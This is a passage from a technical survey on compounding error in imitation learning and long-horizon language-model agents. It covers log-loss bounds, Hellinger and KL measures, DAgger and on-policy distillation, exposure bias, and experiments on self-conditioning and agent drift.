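The older analysis also has two steps, and neither can be improved by itself. The first uses learning theory to limit the average error rate per step to about log(|Π|/δ)/n. Longer recordings don't lower this limit, because all the steps in one recording may carry the same information. The second multiplies this rate by T to bound the chance of any error in a run. The first limit is tight when errors are bunched in rare runs, and the second when they are scattered over all runs. No trained imitator makes both limits tight, because one with errors scattered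 at that rate would disagree with a large share of long recordings, and training would rule it out.

Foster and colleagues show that counting errors instead of using log loss gives a similar guarantee if all the candidates are deterministic and training finds one with no errors on the recordings. But if training stops slightly short of the minimum error count, the factor of T can return. With log loss, a small shortfall adds only a small amount to the bound. That shortfall is summed over a whole run, however, so if it is fixed per token, the total still grows with T.

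### A million demonstrations of a million steps

If log(|Π|/δ) = 1,000 and there are a million demonstrations, the squared Hellinger distance is at most 0.002. If the demonstrator's choices are fixed, the theorem limits the chance of any deviation to 0.008, and the argument above lowers this limit to 0.002. These figures are the same for runs of 1,000 steps and runs of a million steps.

Each demonstration must be as long as the run, however. At one action every six seconds, a run of a million actions takes about 69 days, and a million recordings of that length would take 190,000 years of work. If the engineers have a fixed number N of recorded steps, they have only N/T full-length demonstrations, and the theorem's limit on the chance of any deviation becomes

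8T·log(|Π|/δ)/N

This grows in proportion to T. Run length drops out only for someone whose supply of recordings grows with it.

Shorter recordings can replace longer ones if the work starts afresh each time. If every day resembles the recorded days, the chance of a deviation during a week is at most seven times the limit established from recordings of single days. This guarantee doesn't hold if Friday's work depends on what has accumulated since Monday, because the recordings don't include days that began with such a buildup.

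The number 1,000 is also small. With δ = 0.01, it allows about 10^432 candidates, enough to include every policy that fits in about 180 bytes. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the same calculation would require about 11 trillion demonstrations to bring the squared distance down to 0.002. Networks learn from far less data than such counts suggest, and theorists are still working out why. For infinite classes, Foster and colleagues count how many policies it takes to approximate all the others closely. In a simple model with d adjustable weights, the log of the number of candidates becomes roughly d times a logarithm that contains T, so run length matters again, but only very weakly.

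### What brings the run length back

Sharing parameters across steps keeps log|Π| from growing in proportion to T. If the imitator has a separate policy for each step, the total number of candidates is the product of the numbers at each step, so log|Π| does grow in proportion to T. With 1,000 steps that each add 1,000 to log|Π|, and a million demonstrations, the bound on the squared distance rises to 2, the largest value the squared distance can take.

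In the tabular case, with S states and A actions, A^S deterministic policies ignore the step number, so log|Π| is S·log A. For policies that may change at every step, log|Π| is T·S·log A. If each step can earn a point, the new theorem gives a loss of order S·T²/n for these policies, apart from a factor of log A. This matches the lower bound that Rajaraman and colleagues proved.

Sharing parameters across steps doesn't help if longer tasks require more complicated policies. For example, a program that closes brackets in the right order needs more capacity as the brackets nest more deeply. The set of candidate policies must then grow with T.

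Rewards at every step also make the bound depend on T, because R grows with T. In the million-step example, if each step can earn up to one point, the expected loss is at most 8,000 points out of a million. This limit grows linearly with T but stays at 0.8 percent of the maximum total reward.

With L for the log of the number of policies available at one step, and constants and minor terms left out, the limits on the loss are:

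| Reward | Fixed choices, shared parameters | Fixed choices, separate parameters | Random choices, shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass or fail per run | L/n | TL/n | √(L/n) |
| Up to one point per step | TL/n | T²L/n | T·√(L/n) |

The last column has a square root because small differences in random choices are hard to detect. Suppose the clerk picks the better of two suppliers 60 percent of the time, and the assistant does so 59 percent of the time. Telling the clerk and the assistant apart takes on the order of 10,000 recordings. It takes about a million if the difference is 0.1 percentage points, so a tenfold smaller loss requires a hundred times as much data.

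Randomness slows learning in this way only if it affects the reward. Foster and colleagues measure this effect with σ², the sum over all steps of the average squared change in expected reward caused by the demonstrator's random choice. A random choice between two equally good greetings adds nothing to σ². The leading term of their bound is √(σ²·log(|Π|/δ)/n). Since σ² can't exceed the variance of the total reward, lengthening a run that is graded with a single pass or fail doesn't raise this limit. With rewards at every step, σ² can reach T², but it is at most proportional to T if no single action changes the expected total by more than a fixed number of points. They also prove that no method can remove the square root in general.

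For rare events, the Hellinger bound is better than the square root suggests. Merging outcomes doesn't increase this distance either. If an event has probability y under the clerk and x under the assistant, it follows that

√x ≤ √y + H

With H² = 0.002, the total variation distance could be as large as 0.045. But if the clerk would delete the archive once in a million runs, the probability that the assistant deletes it is at most (0.001 + 0.045)², or about 0.002. For an action she would never take, the bound is H² itself, which shrinks as fast as 1/n, however random her other choices are.

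### When questions still help

Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method improves on these rates for every set of candidates. Their counterexample resembles the rare accounting setting. Suppose there are n recordings, and the setting affects one run in n, on average, and lasts for the whole run. The clerk would follow one of two procedures in that setting, and nothing in ordinary runs shows which. There is about a 37 percent chance that none of the recordings includes the setting, in which case the assistant must guess. With 1,000 recordings and 100,000 steps worth a point each, the assistant loses about 18 points per run on average.

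An assistant that practices and asks for corrections does no better here, because the setting is just as rare in its practice runs. The loss still grows as T/n, as it does for behavior cloning, even though she can repair any mistake at once, since a wrong action loses only one point.

The theorem doesn't rule out gains for particular sets of candidates, and Foster and colleagues describe several. When each step has its own parameters, a version of DAgger trained with log loss replaces R in the bound with the recoverability measure u. This is a large improvement if the clerk can repair any mistake while losing few points. When the steps share parameters, it generally isn't a large improvement unless u is well below one point.

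Corrections can also spare the imitator from learning something difficult. In a two-step example, the demonstrator's first action follows a complicated random pattern, and the second can make up for a poor first action by a simple rule. An imitator trained on recordings has to learn the pattern, but one trained with DAgger can do badly at the first step and learn the simple rule for the second, which takes only a few runs. Observing how good or bad each action's outcome is, as AggreVaTe does, can help in a similar way because it shows when a complicated choice makes little difference.

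Deliberate exploration can also help. In the accounting example, an assistant allowed to switch on the rare setting itself could ask the clerk about it and learn what to do in one run. DAgger doesn't do this, because it asks only about situations that the current imitator reaches. Foster and colleagues call their examples somewhat contrived, but the examples show that the comparison depends on what the learner is allowed to do as well as on how long it runs.

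The comparison also depends on how one counts the demonstrator's labor. The theorem counts whole trajectories, so 100,000 answers in one trajectory count the same as a single answer. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts each labeled state instead. It proves that, by this measure, a variant of DAgger that collects one label per round can beat behavior cloning, provided that mistakes are easy to recover from. In the accounting example, one answer per run would give the learner as much information as a complete recording.

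Asking the demonstrator questions helps most when she makes mistakes that the imitator should not copy. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, suppose that at each step she acts as intended with probability 1 − η and otherwise takes an action drawn from a noise distribution. Log-loss training can still copy her actual behavior, including the mistakes, with no explicit dependence on the run length T. But recovering her intended behavior from recordings can require a number of demonstrations that grows as (1 − η)^(−T), even if the engineers know the noise distribution exactly.

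A situation that arises only after a flawless start shows why the growth is exponential. If the clerk slips on 1 percent of steps, only about one recording in 23,000 gets through 1,000 steps without a slip. With interaction, an assistant that already acts correctly can reach the situation itself and ask the clerk, whose answers there are right 99 percent of the time. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of runs required with interaction grows at most as a power of T. It doesn't depend on T if the intended choices are fixed and the noise is mild enough and spread over many actions.

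They tested this on a small language model that learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. The teacher made an error with probability 0.2 at each token and wrote only random tokens once an error had appeared in the text. Behavior cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from more than a million interactions. The new method, in which the student always wrote its most probable tokens during training, reached perfect accuracy. When the teacher made no errors, behavior cloning learned fastest.

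### When no candidate matches the demonstrator

Realizability is a reasonable assumption when a language model copies another model of the same design. It is much less plausible when the demonstrator is a person, or when a small model copies a large one. When the assumption fails, the guarantee gains a term for the distance between the demonstrator and the best candidate. How that term depends on T varies with the measure of distance.

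Foster and colleagues extend their theorem using the *chi-squared divergence*, χ², which is the average of P/Q over the demonstrator's trajectories, minus 1. The extra term in the limit on H² is 2 log(1 + χ²) for the best candidate, with no separate factor of T. But if the demonstrator's choices are fixed and the best candidate gives each of them probability 1 − ε, log(1 + χ²) is about Tε, so the extra term still grows with run length.

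Rohatgi and colleagues ask for a guarantee in Hellinger distance alone:

H²(P, Q) ≤ C · (smallest H² that any candidate achieves) + statistical error

The statistical error vanishes as n grows, and the factor C measures how much worse than the best candidate the trained imitator may remain. For log-loss training, C can provably grow in proportion to T.

The rare accounting setting shows why. Suppose the clerk's choices are fixed and training has only two candidates, neither of them right. The "bunched" candidate is perfect in ordinary runs, but under the rare setting it gives her action a probability of only 1 percent at every step. The "scattered" candidate gives her action a probability of 99.99 percent everywhere. Over 100,000 steps they compare as follows:

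| Candidate | Joint KL | Chance of any deviation | Squared Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunched: wrong in one run out of 10,000 | 46 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Scattered: wrong in one step out of 10,000 | 10 | 0.99995 | 1.99 |

With enough recordings, log-loss training selects the scattered candidate because that candidate has the lower KL divergence, and more recordings make this choice more certain. Yet the scattered candidate deviates in nearly every run, and its squared Hellinger distance is about 10,000 times the other candidate's.

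A different training rule, the *ρ-estimator* from statistics, would choose the bunched candidate. That candidate's log loss is lower by 10 in an ordinary recording but higher by about 460,500 in a rare one, so under log loss one rare recording outweighs 46,000 ordinary ones. The ρ-estimator compares candidates in pairs and limits each recording's influence to between −1 and 1, so the bunched candidate wins by roughly 9,999 to 1. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this method keeps C below a constant that doesn't depend on T. But it is impractical for large models because it has to find the candidate that does best against its strongest rival, using a product of T ratios for each recording.

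Researchers have looked for practical methods in between. If every candidate gives each recorded action at least 1/W of the probability the demonstrator gives it, log-loss training has a C of about T·log W, with an additional factor that depends on the failure probability. Splitting the data, training several imitators and comparing them with the ρ-estimator removes that factor. When the demonstrator is a language model, engineers can also mix a little of the demonstrator's own probability into the training loss, which replaces log W with a logarithm of T and n.

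Methods that add up a loss over steps can't do fundamentally better. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when each step has its own parameters, every such method has a C proportional to T in some problem, even with unlimited data. But the best candidate's error in their proof is only 2^(−T), so C times that error is also tiny for long runs. They leave open whether a stronger example exists for all such methods.

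Their result on computing time covers all efficient algorithms but is weaker. For a simplified language model with fixed features and adjustable weights, a standard cryptographic assumption implies that no efficient algorithm can keep C constant. The proven lower bound on C grows more slowly than any power of T, so an efficient algorithm might still achieve a factor such as √T. When the vocabulary has only two tokens, an efficient algorithm can divide the factor of T by any fixed number, though larger numbers take more computation.

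### The same problem measured by KL

Xu and colleagues, in their 2026 work on joint KL, obtain a result that looks like the opposite. If the log of P/Q is at most G at each step, log-loss training achieves a joint KL of at most a constant times

smallest KL that any candidate achieves + (T·G + 1)·log(|Π|/δ)/n

Here |Π| counts policies with shared parameters. The first term has no factor of T, but the second grows with T. For squared Hellinger distance, T multiplies the approximation error and leaves the estimation error of shared policies alone:

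| Measure | Factor on approximation error | Estimation error, shared parameters | Estimation error, separate parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger | up to about T | L/n | TL/n |
| Joint KL | constant | TL/n | TL/n, with an extra log T |

Both results are correct, as the two candidates above show. Log-loss training minimizes KL divergence, so by that measure it picks the better candidate and doesn't amplify error. The other candidate is better by Hellinger distance, which log-loss training doesn't minimize.

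The estimation errors differ because a rare run adds at most a constant times its probability to the squared Hellinger distance, while its contribution to KL can grow with every step. A setting that affects one run in n may not appear in any of the recordings. Guessing it wrong adds at most 2/n to the squared Hellinger distance but can add on the order of T/n to the joint KL.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this growth can occur even when a single shared parameter describes the demonstrator exactly. In its example, any method that selects one of the candidates has a joint KL of at least T/(4n) with probability at least 0.25. For a million recordings of a million steps each, this lower bound on the KL is 0.25. At that KL, Pinsker's inequality allows a total variation distance of up to about 0.35, far above what the Hellinger guarantee permits for a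 small set of candidates.

Chen and colleagues suggest measuring *coverage* instead of KL divergence. Coverage is the chance that a run by the demonstrator is at least N times less probable under the imitator. A few extreme runs can dominate the KL, whereas coverage measures only how often such runs occur. When they trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the final KL grew in proportion to sequence length, but coverage didn't get worse. Good coverage means the right answer is likely to turn up among many attempts, but it doesn't prevent the imitator from adding actions the demonstrator would never take.

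Xu and colleagues prefer KL partly because more data can reduce the term that grows with T. They describe the amplification under Hellinger distance as an artifact of the measure. But the scattered candidate does depart from the clerk in almost every run, so someone who needs flawless runs would be right to prefer the other candidate. If only the average number of wrong actions matters, the two are about equally good.

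The approximation error can still be large even if the guarantee multiplies it only by a constant. If the best candidate differs from the demonstrator by a KL of 10⁻⁶ per token, its joint KL reaches 1 after a million tokens. Lowering it requires a better set of candidates, such as a larger model or one that sees the same information as the clerk, rather than more recordings. Foster and colleagues expect that much of the error growth seen in practice comes from such limits of architecture, data and optimization, and not from next-token prediction itself.

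## Experiments with imitators over short and long runs

Foster and colleagues tested their theorem by training small imitators on runs of different lengths. In each test, the demonstrator was a neural network. They recorded a number of its runs, all T steps long, and trained a second network on them with log loss, starting from random parameters. The second network had the same design as the demonstrator, so it could represent the demonstrator's policy. The researchers also rescaled the rewards so that a long run wasn't worth more than a short one.

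One demonstrator controlled the joints of a simulated stick figure that earns points for walking to the right. As the run length T rose from 50 to 500 steps, the imitator's loss relative to the demonstrator hardly changed. In the Atari shooting game Beamrider, the loss shrank as runs got longer. Foster and colleagues suspect that this is because longer recordings contain more examples. A 500-step recording contains ten times as many decisions as a 50-step one, all made by the same policy. These results agree with the theorem for the case it covers, a fixed number of recordings. The tests didn't examine what happens when engineers divide a fixed amount of recorded time into fewer, longer runs.

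The walker's errors didn't grow exponentially, although its continuous actions made that possible in principle. This fits the theory, because the theorem on exponential growth describes the worst problem in a family, not a typical one.

Error grew with length in a bracket-completion task. A small language model received the beginning of a sequence with three kinds of brackets and had to close every open one in the right order. With the number of recordings fixed, the model failed more often on longer sequences. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, which requires a more complicated policy for longer sequences. Their rough measure of complexity, the logarithm of the product of the sizes of the demonstrator's weight matrices, also rose with length. In a simple driving game, both this measure and the loss rose only slightly. Their theory predicts this explanation, though two tasks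 are thin evidence for it.

### Text that continues a model's own text

Text generation researchers call their version of covariate shift *exposure bias*, and many expected it to make a model's text steadily worse.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, found almost no such decline. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages of 20 to 60 words, some taken from real articles and others written by the model itself. The continuations of real text scored only about 1 percent better on standard automatic measures, and the gap did not widen as the passages got longer. Human raters also saw little difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the quality of the writing at most 0.04 points higher after real text, and its consistency with the passage about 0.12 points higher.

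In another test, one language model served as the demonstrator and a smaller one learned from its output, so He and colleagues could compare the two models' next-word probabilities directly. The divergence was at most about 3 percent larger after the imitator's own text than after the demonstrator's. Shuffling the words of a passage nearly doubled the divergence, but the effect faded as the model generated more text, which He and colleagues call *self-recovery*.

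Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion. They had GPT-2 continue Wikipedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens and used a second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, as the demonstrator. At each position they measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. They report that the accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length.

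If errors didn't feed back at all, the total error would be Tε. The measured total was 39 percent higher than this when GPT-2 sampled tokens from its own probabilities, and 61 percent higher when it always chose the most probable token. The total grew faster than linearly with length, as the theory of compounding error predicts, but it stayed far below the worst case of T²ε, which would be about 500 times Tε at this length.

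Differences in method probably account for much of the disagreement. Always choosing the most probable token produces text unlike both human writing and the model's own typical output, and in this test the text was extremely repetitive. He and colleagues mainly used random sampling. Their imitator had also learned from the demonstrator's text, while Arora and colleagues compared plain GPT-2 with a version that had received extra training. A few very strange passages can also dominate an average KL divergence.

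*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports a similar measurement for a newer model that handles images and text. It sums the per-token KL divergence between teacher and student, once on reference texts and once on the student's own. The gap between the two totals widens with length. But the gap would widen even if the error per token stayed constant, as long as it was slightly higher on the student's own text, so the widening alone doesn't show that earlier errors cause later ones.

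### Carrying out a plan that someone else has made

An early mistake matters more in a running total than in an encyclopedia article, because every later answer depends on the earlier ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a running-total task to test whether language models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they make mistakes while carrying out a good plan.

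The model had a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, it received one word, looked up its number and added it to the total. Because the model was given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), all its mistakes were in execution.

Almost all the models Sinha and colleagues tested got the first turn right nearly every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong. This accuracy also fell as the run went on, so the models were making new errors more often as well as carrying old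 ones forward.

Accuracy could fall over a long run because the text in front of the model gets longer or because that text contains more mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that had a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone lowers their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history had no errors. But accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*.

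Here the error rate rises after a mistake, whereas the copying predictor in Kääriäinen's example slips at the same rate before and after one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the rise comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text. Suppose one writer in ten gets 30 percent of sums wrong and the others get 1 percent wrong. A reader who doesn't know which writer is at work should put the chance of an error in the first sum at 3.9 percent. If the first sum is wrong, the writer is probably the careless one, and the chance of an error in the second rises to 23 percent. A perfect imitator of this group would show the same jump, so self-conditioning can occur even when the KL between the demonstrator and the imitator is zero, if the demonstrator is a mixture of people with different habits.

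Showing the model only its most recent turns reduced the problem. This works for a running total, because the last answer contains everything required for the next step, but it would not work for a clerk's assistant that has to remember what a customer wrote in a much earlier message. *LEAD* (2026), which studies long sequences of simple puzzle steps, finds that shortening the context matters less than giving the model each step as a separate task.

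Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in realistic tasks by reading annotated records of failed agent runs. They estimate that something like self-conditioning was present in about 20 percent of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33 percent on WebShop, a shopping test, and 48 percent on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These estimates are rough, because an agent may repeat a mistake when the same misunderstanding persists, whether or not it can see the earlier attempt.

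### Which part of the work fails

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) ran a similar test for 400 steps on Qwen3-8B, without letting the model reason before it answered. At each step, the model received a short record and had to add two numbers, increase a counter by one and report whether it had seen the record's code before. The model's answers, including its mistakes, stayed in its history.

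Error rates differed greatly between parts of the task, which a single average would have hidden. The model made no errors on the counter in 8,000 steps. Its arithmetic error rate showed no clear rise, although the data don't rule out a moderate one. The chance of a first mistake in recognizing repeated codes rose from 0.2 percent per step in the first half of a run to 1.1 percent in the second. Some of that rise came from codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier. The model also reported new codes as old ones more often, once in 3,860 cases during the first half and 39 times in 3,740 during the second.

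Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each step, and the counter failed in all 20 runs. In another test, he added 10 to the counter in one of the model's past answers and let it continue. The model kept counting from the wrong value in all 20 runs. When each new message began with a reminder of the correct value, the counter returned to it within two steps.

The altered counter is a clear example of an error that persists without causing further mistakes. The model keeps adding one correctly, but to the wrong number, like the assistant that starts from a wrong opening balance. The experiment also shows that such an error can be easy to repair when something outside the model keeps the correct value. The experimenter supplied that value in this test, but in ordinary work it would have to come from a database or a bank statement.

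### Reasoning before answering

All these models answered immediately. Sinha and colleagues repeated the running-total test with Qwen3's "thinking" models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before each answer. The thinking models showed no self-conditioning, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

They offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which may weaken the tendency to continue a text in the same style. The models also didn't refer to their earlier answers while they reasoned, so the errors may have had little influence. The second explanation would make the result less general, since many tasks require a model to read its earlier work.

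Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested such a case. They gave 11 reasoning models a problem together with one or two wrong solutions and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. Most open models did much worse than when they started fresh, while the leading closed models lost little. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition:

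| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

Qwen3-32B belongs to the model family in which Sinha and colleagues found that thinking removed the effect, so reasoning doesn't protect a model in every task. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy either. In a number puzzle whose solutions can be compared step by step, the new attempts resembled the wrong draft more than attempts from scratch did. GPT-OSS-20B also got worse as it repeatedly revised its own answers, while majority voting among independent attempts steadily improved its results.

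The wrong drafts usually came from other models, so most of the table shows the effect of reading mistakes in general, not specifically the model's own. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into the conversation as if the model had given them earlier, using the model's own failed programs for the coding test. Performance fell by 38 percent on geometry problems and 40 percent on coding across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In smaller models, it kept falling as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Nobody in these conversations pointed out the errors, whereas a software agent usually gets an error message.

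An error message may not stop a small model from repeating a command that just failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies this behavior in small agents and distinguishes two possible causes. The agent may not understand the error, in which case a clearer message or a better model should help. Or the presence of the failed command in the context may make the agent more likely to copy it, in which case rewording the message won't help, and engineers have to remove the command from the context or block the agent from issuing it again.

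Models also recover from errors on their own. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into a model's written reasoning and let it continue. The model openly corrected the error in 27 percent of cases and reached the right answer without mentioning the error in another 45 percent. In the remaining 28 percent, the error led to a wrong answer. The worst-case theorems assume the worst possible outcome after any first deviation, which was too pessimistic for nearly three quarters of these runs.

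Training can make models more likely to recover from mistakes, but the result depends on the method. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial mistakes into worked solutions and trained models to recognize and correct them. This barely helped, because the models' own mistakes differed from the artificial ones. Even when a model detected its error, it often made the same error again. Nam and colleagues also used artificial mistakes, but they trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model had to find its own way to a correct answer instead of imitating corrections as in Wu and colleagues' method. When the context contained wrong answers, their models did 43 to 60 percent better than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

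A step-by-step reasoner may also fail to recover because it doesn't look far enough ahead. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) finds that in environments with fixed, predictable rules, agents that choose the best-looking next step rarely succeed after an early mistake. Agents that compare whole continuations before acting recover from mistakes at any point in the run.

Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which each event must trigger the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage scenes as on short ones. Its score fell less when the model worked through OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI. The benchmark doesn't separate the effect of earlier errors from the greater difficulty of fitting 13 stages together, so it can't show whether self-conditioning persists in these models.

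### How far a student's runs drift from its teacher's

Researchers can compare an imitator's runs with its demonstrator's when agents work with real tools, where it is hard to plant errors in every step. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues did this for agents that repair software in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (2025). They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the demonstrator and trained two smaller models on its runs by behavior cloning.

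Lauffer and colleagues took ten software bugs and recorded 50 runs by each model. A separate embedding model converted the history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, giving similar texts similar lists. For each turn, they fitted one bell-shaped distribution to a sample of the student's histories and another to a sample of the teacher's, then computed the *Fréchet distance* between the two, which grows when the distributions have different centers or different spreads.

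The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. Two samples of the teacher's runs stayed close together throughout, so chance differences between runs don't explain the growth.

This is good evidence of covariate shift but a poor measure of how bad it is. Each history contains all the earlier turns, so a difference at turn 12 is still part of the history at turn 40. The distance would also grow if the student found an equally good repair by another route or wrote in a different style. Each sample also contained only ten runs, very few for fitting a distribution over 4,096 numbers.

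### Letting the teacher take over

The better test is to train the student on situations it reaches itself and see whether its work improves. Lauffer and colleagues let the student begin each repair and handed control to the teacher at a random turn between 0 and 30. The teacher finished the repair without being told that another model had started it. The researchers kept only runs in which the final repair passed the project's tests, and trained the student only on the teacher's turns. In one of these runs, the student failed to locate a bug in 29 turns, and the teacher then found and fixed it.

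They evaluated the students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems where a repair counts only if it passes hidden or existing tests. The larger student, with 32 billion parameters, solved 31.2 percent before this training. About 2,000 further recordings of the teacher working alone raised this to 34.4 percent. A similar number of recordings, half of them with a handover, raised it to 39.0 percent, which is 23 more problems than with the teacher alone. The best mixture contained more recordings of the teacher alone and reached 40.0 percent.

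The masking was essential for this student. When it also trained on its own part of the runs, it scored 31.8 percent, hardly better than with no extra training, even though all of those runs ended in a successful repair. A successful run can contain many bad steps, and behavior cloning copies them along with the good ones. Lauffer and colleagues also removed runs in which an agent repeated the same action or kept reading files in a loop. Leaving these in lowered the score from 40.0 to 36.4 percent.

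They also tested when the teacher should take over. Handovers in the first six turns gave 31.0 percent, and later ones gave between 32.4 and 32.6 percent. With 500 problems, each figure has a sampling error of about two percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance.

### DAgger and on-policy distillation

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* stays closer to the original DAgger algorithm, using the variant in which the teacher takes a shrinking share of the turns. The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model.

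The study compares this with on-policy distillation. As in DAgger, the teacher gives guidance in situations the student has reached, but it scores the student's tokens instead of supplying its own action to copy. This requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models may not provide. The method also works poorly at first with a weak student, because the teacher has to score runs that are already hopeless.

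The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems each student solved, out of the 466 that ran in the researchers' setup:

| Training after the initial model | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Behavior cloning on successful teacher runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
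| DAgger, turn by turn | 27.3 | 29.8 |

DAgger beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 percentage points for one student and 3.6 for the other. Each figure again has a sampling error of about two points, but DAgger came first for both students. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less fair, because that method trained on only 293 problems while the others trained on 2,338.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* also measured the reverse KL between the smaller student and the teacher on the student's own runs. With behavior cloning, the reverse KL fell from 0.27 per token to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. More recordings of the teacher made the student match the teacher less closely in the situations the student reached itself, as expected under covariate shift. With DAgger, the reverse KL stayed near 0.10.

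Even a KL of 0.10 per token is large by the standards of the theorems. By the chain rule, it adds up to 1,000 over a run in which the student writes 10,000 tokens, so the resulting bound on total variation distance gives no information. The student's runs are easy to tell from the teacher's, yet the student solves more problems than students trained in other ways. For these agents, the KL is useful for comparing training methods but not for bounding the chance of failure.

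Corrections can produce a student that outperforms its teacher. In Zhang, Yu and colleagues' *LLM4Cov* (2026), models write programs that test computer-chip designs, and a simulator measures how much of each design the tests exercise. The student writes several drafts, the teacher revises the worst one, and the student trains on the revision that improves the result most. Later in training, the student also learns from its own best revisions. A student with 4 billion parameters passed 69.2 percent of the tasks, compared with 63.9 percent for its teacher. The simulator's measurements determine which revisions the student copies, so imitation alone doesn't explain this result.

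The same study includes a small test of how much a model's history matters. The teacher passed 63.9 percent of tasks when it was given only its latest program and the simulator's response to it, and 59.5 percent when it was given the full record of its earlier attempts. Before training, the smaller model did about equally well either way.

### Evidence about mechanisms, and about harm

The evidence is strongest for errors that spread through the context, because researchers deliberately changed the history and observed the effect. A wrong value can persist through otherwise correct steps, and visible mistakes can make new ones more likely. The second effect is strong in models that answer immediately and varies widely among models that reason first. The evidence for covariate shift in software agents is weaker, because a gain from corrections could also come from better or more varied training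 data. Still, the growing distance between histories and the rise in reverse KL under behavior cloning make covariate shift the more likely explanation for at least part of the gain. None of these language-model experiments found that error grew exponentially.

Nearly all of these experiments measure whether an agent fails at a task, not whether it does harm. An agent that leaves a bug unfixed gets the same score as one that deletes the whole project, because both fail the same tests. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in a model's history, but their results don't show whether a model that has taken one destructive action becomes more likely to take another. Researchers could test this by planting a destructive action in an agent's history and counting how many more it takes in a simulated office, where it can't delete anything real.

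## What records of long agent runs show

In the simplest model of a long run, each step fails independently with probability ε, and the run succeeds only if no step fails. The chance of success over T steps is then (1 − ε)^T, the same formula used earlier for the chance that a run never departs from the demonstrator. Success is rare once T is several times 1/ε.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks in 2023 against language models that write one token after another. He let e stand for the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. He concluded that this couldn't be fixed without a major redesign.

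LeCun counts a token as an error if no correct answer begins with the text up to and including that token, so no later token can correct it. If the error probability e can differ from token to token, the chance of success is exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ). His conclusion also requires these error probabilities to stay at about the same level however long the text gets, and critics have given two reasons why they may not.

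A model can notice a mistake and repair it. Suppose an agent goes wrong with probability 0.001 per step and, once wrong, recovers with probability 0.05 per step. Over a long run it is on track about 98 percent of the time, and that share doesn't fall as the run continues. But if one mistake in 100 is beyond repair, the chance of avoiding all such mistakes over 100,000 steps is only about 37 percent. That chance still decays exponentially with the number of steps, but a hundred times more slowly than if no mistake could be repaired.

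The other reason is that most tokens are easy. If an answer of 10,000 tokens contains 20 real decisions, each with a 1 percent chance of error, it is correct 82 percent of the time. Spelling the same answer out in 20,000 tokens doesn't change that. In that case, the formula should count decisions instead of tokens, and longer tasks are harder only to the extent that they contain more decisions.

### The length of tasks agents complete

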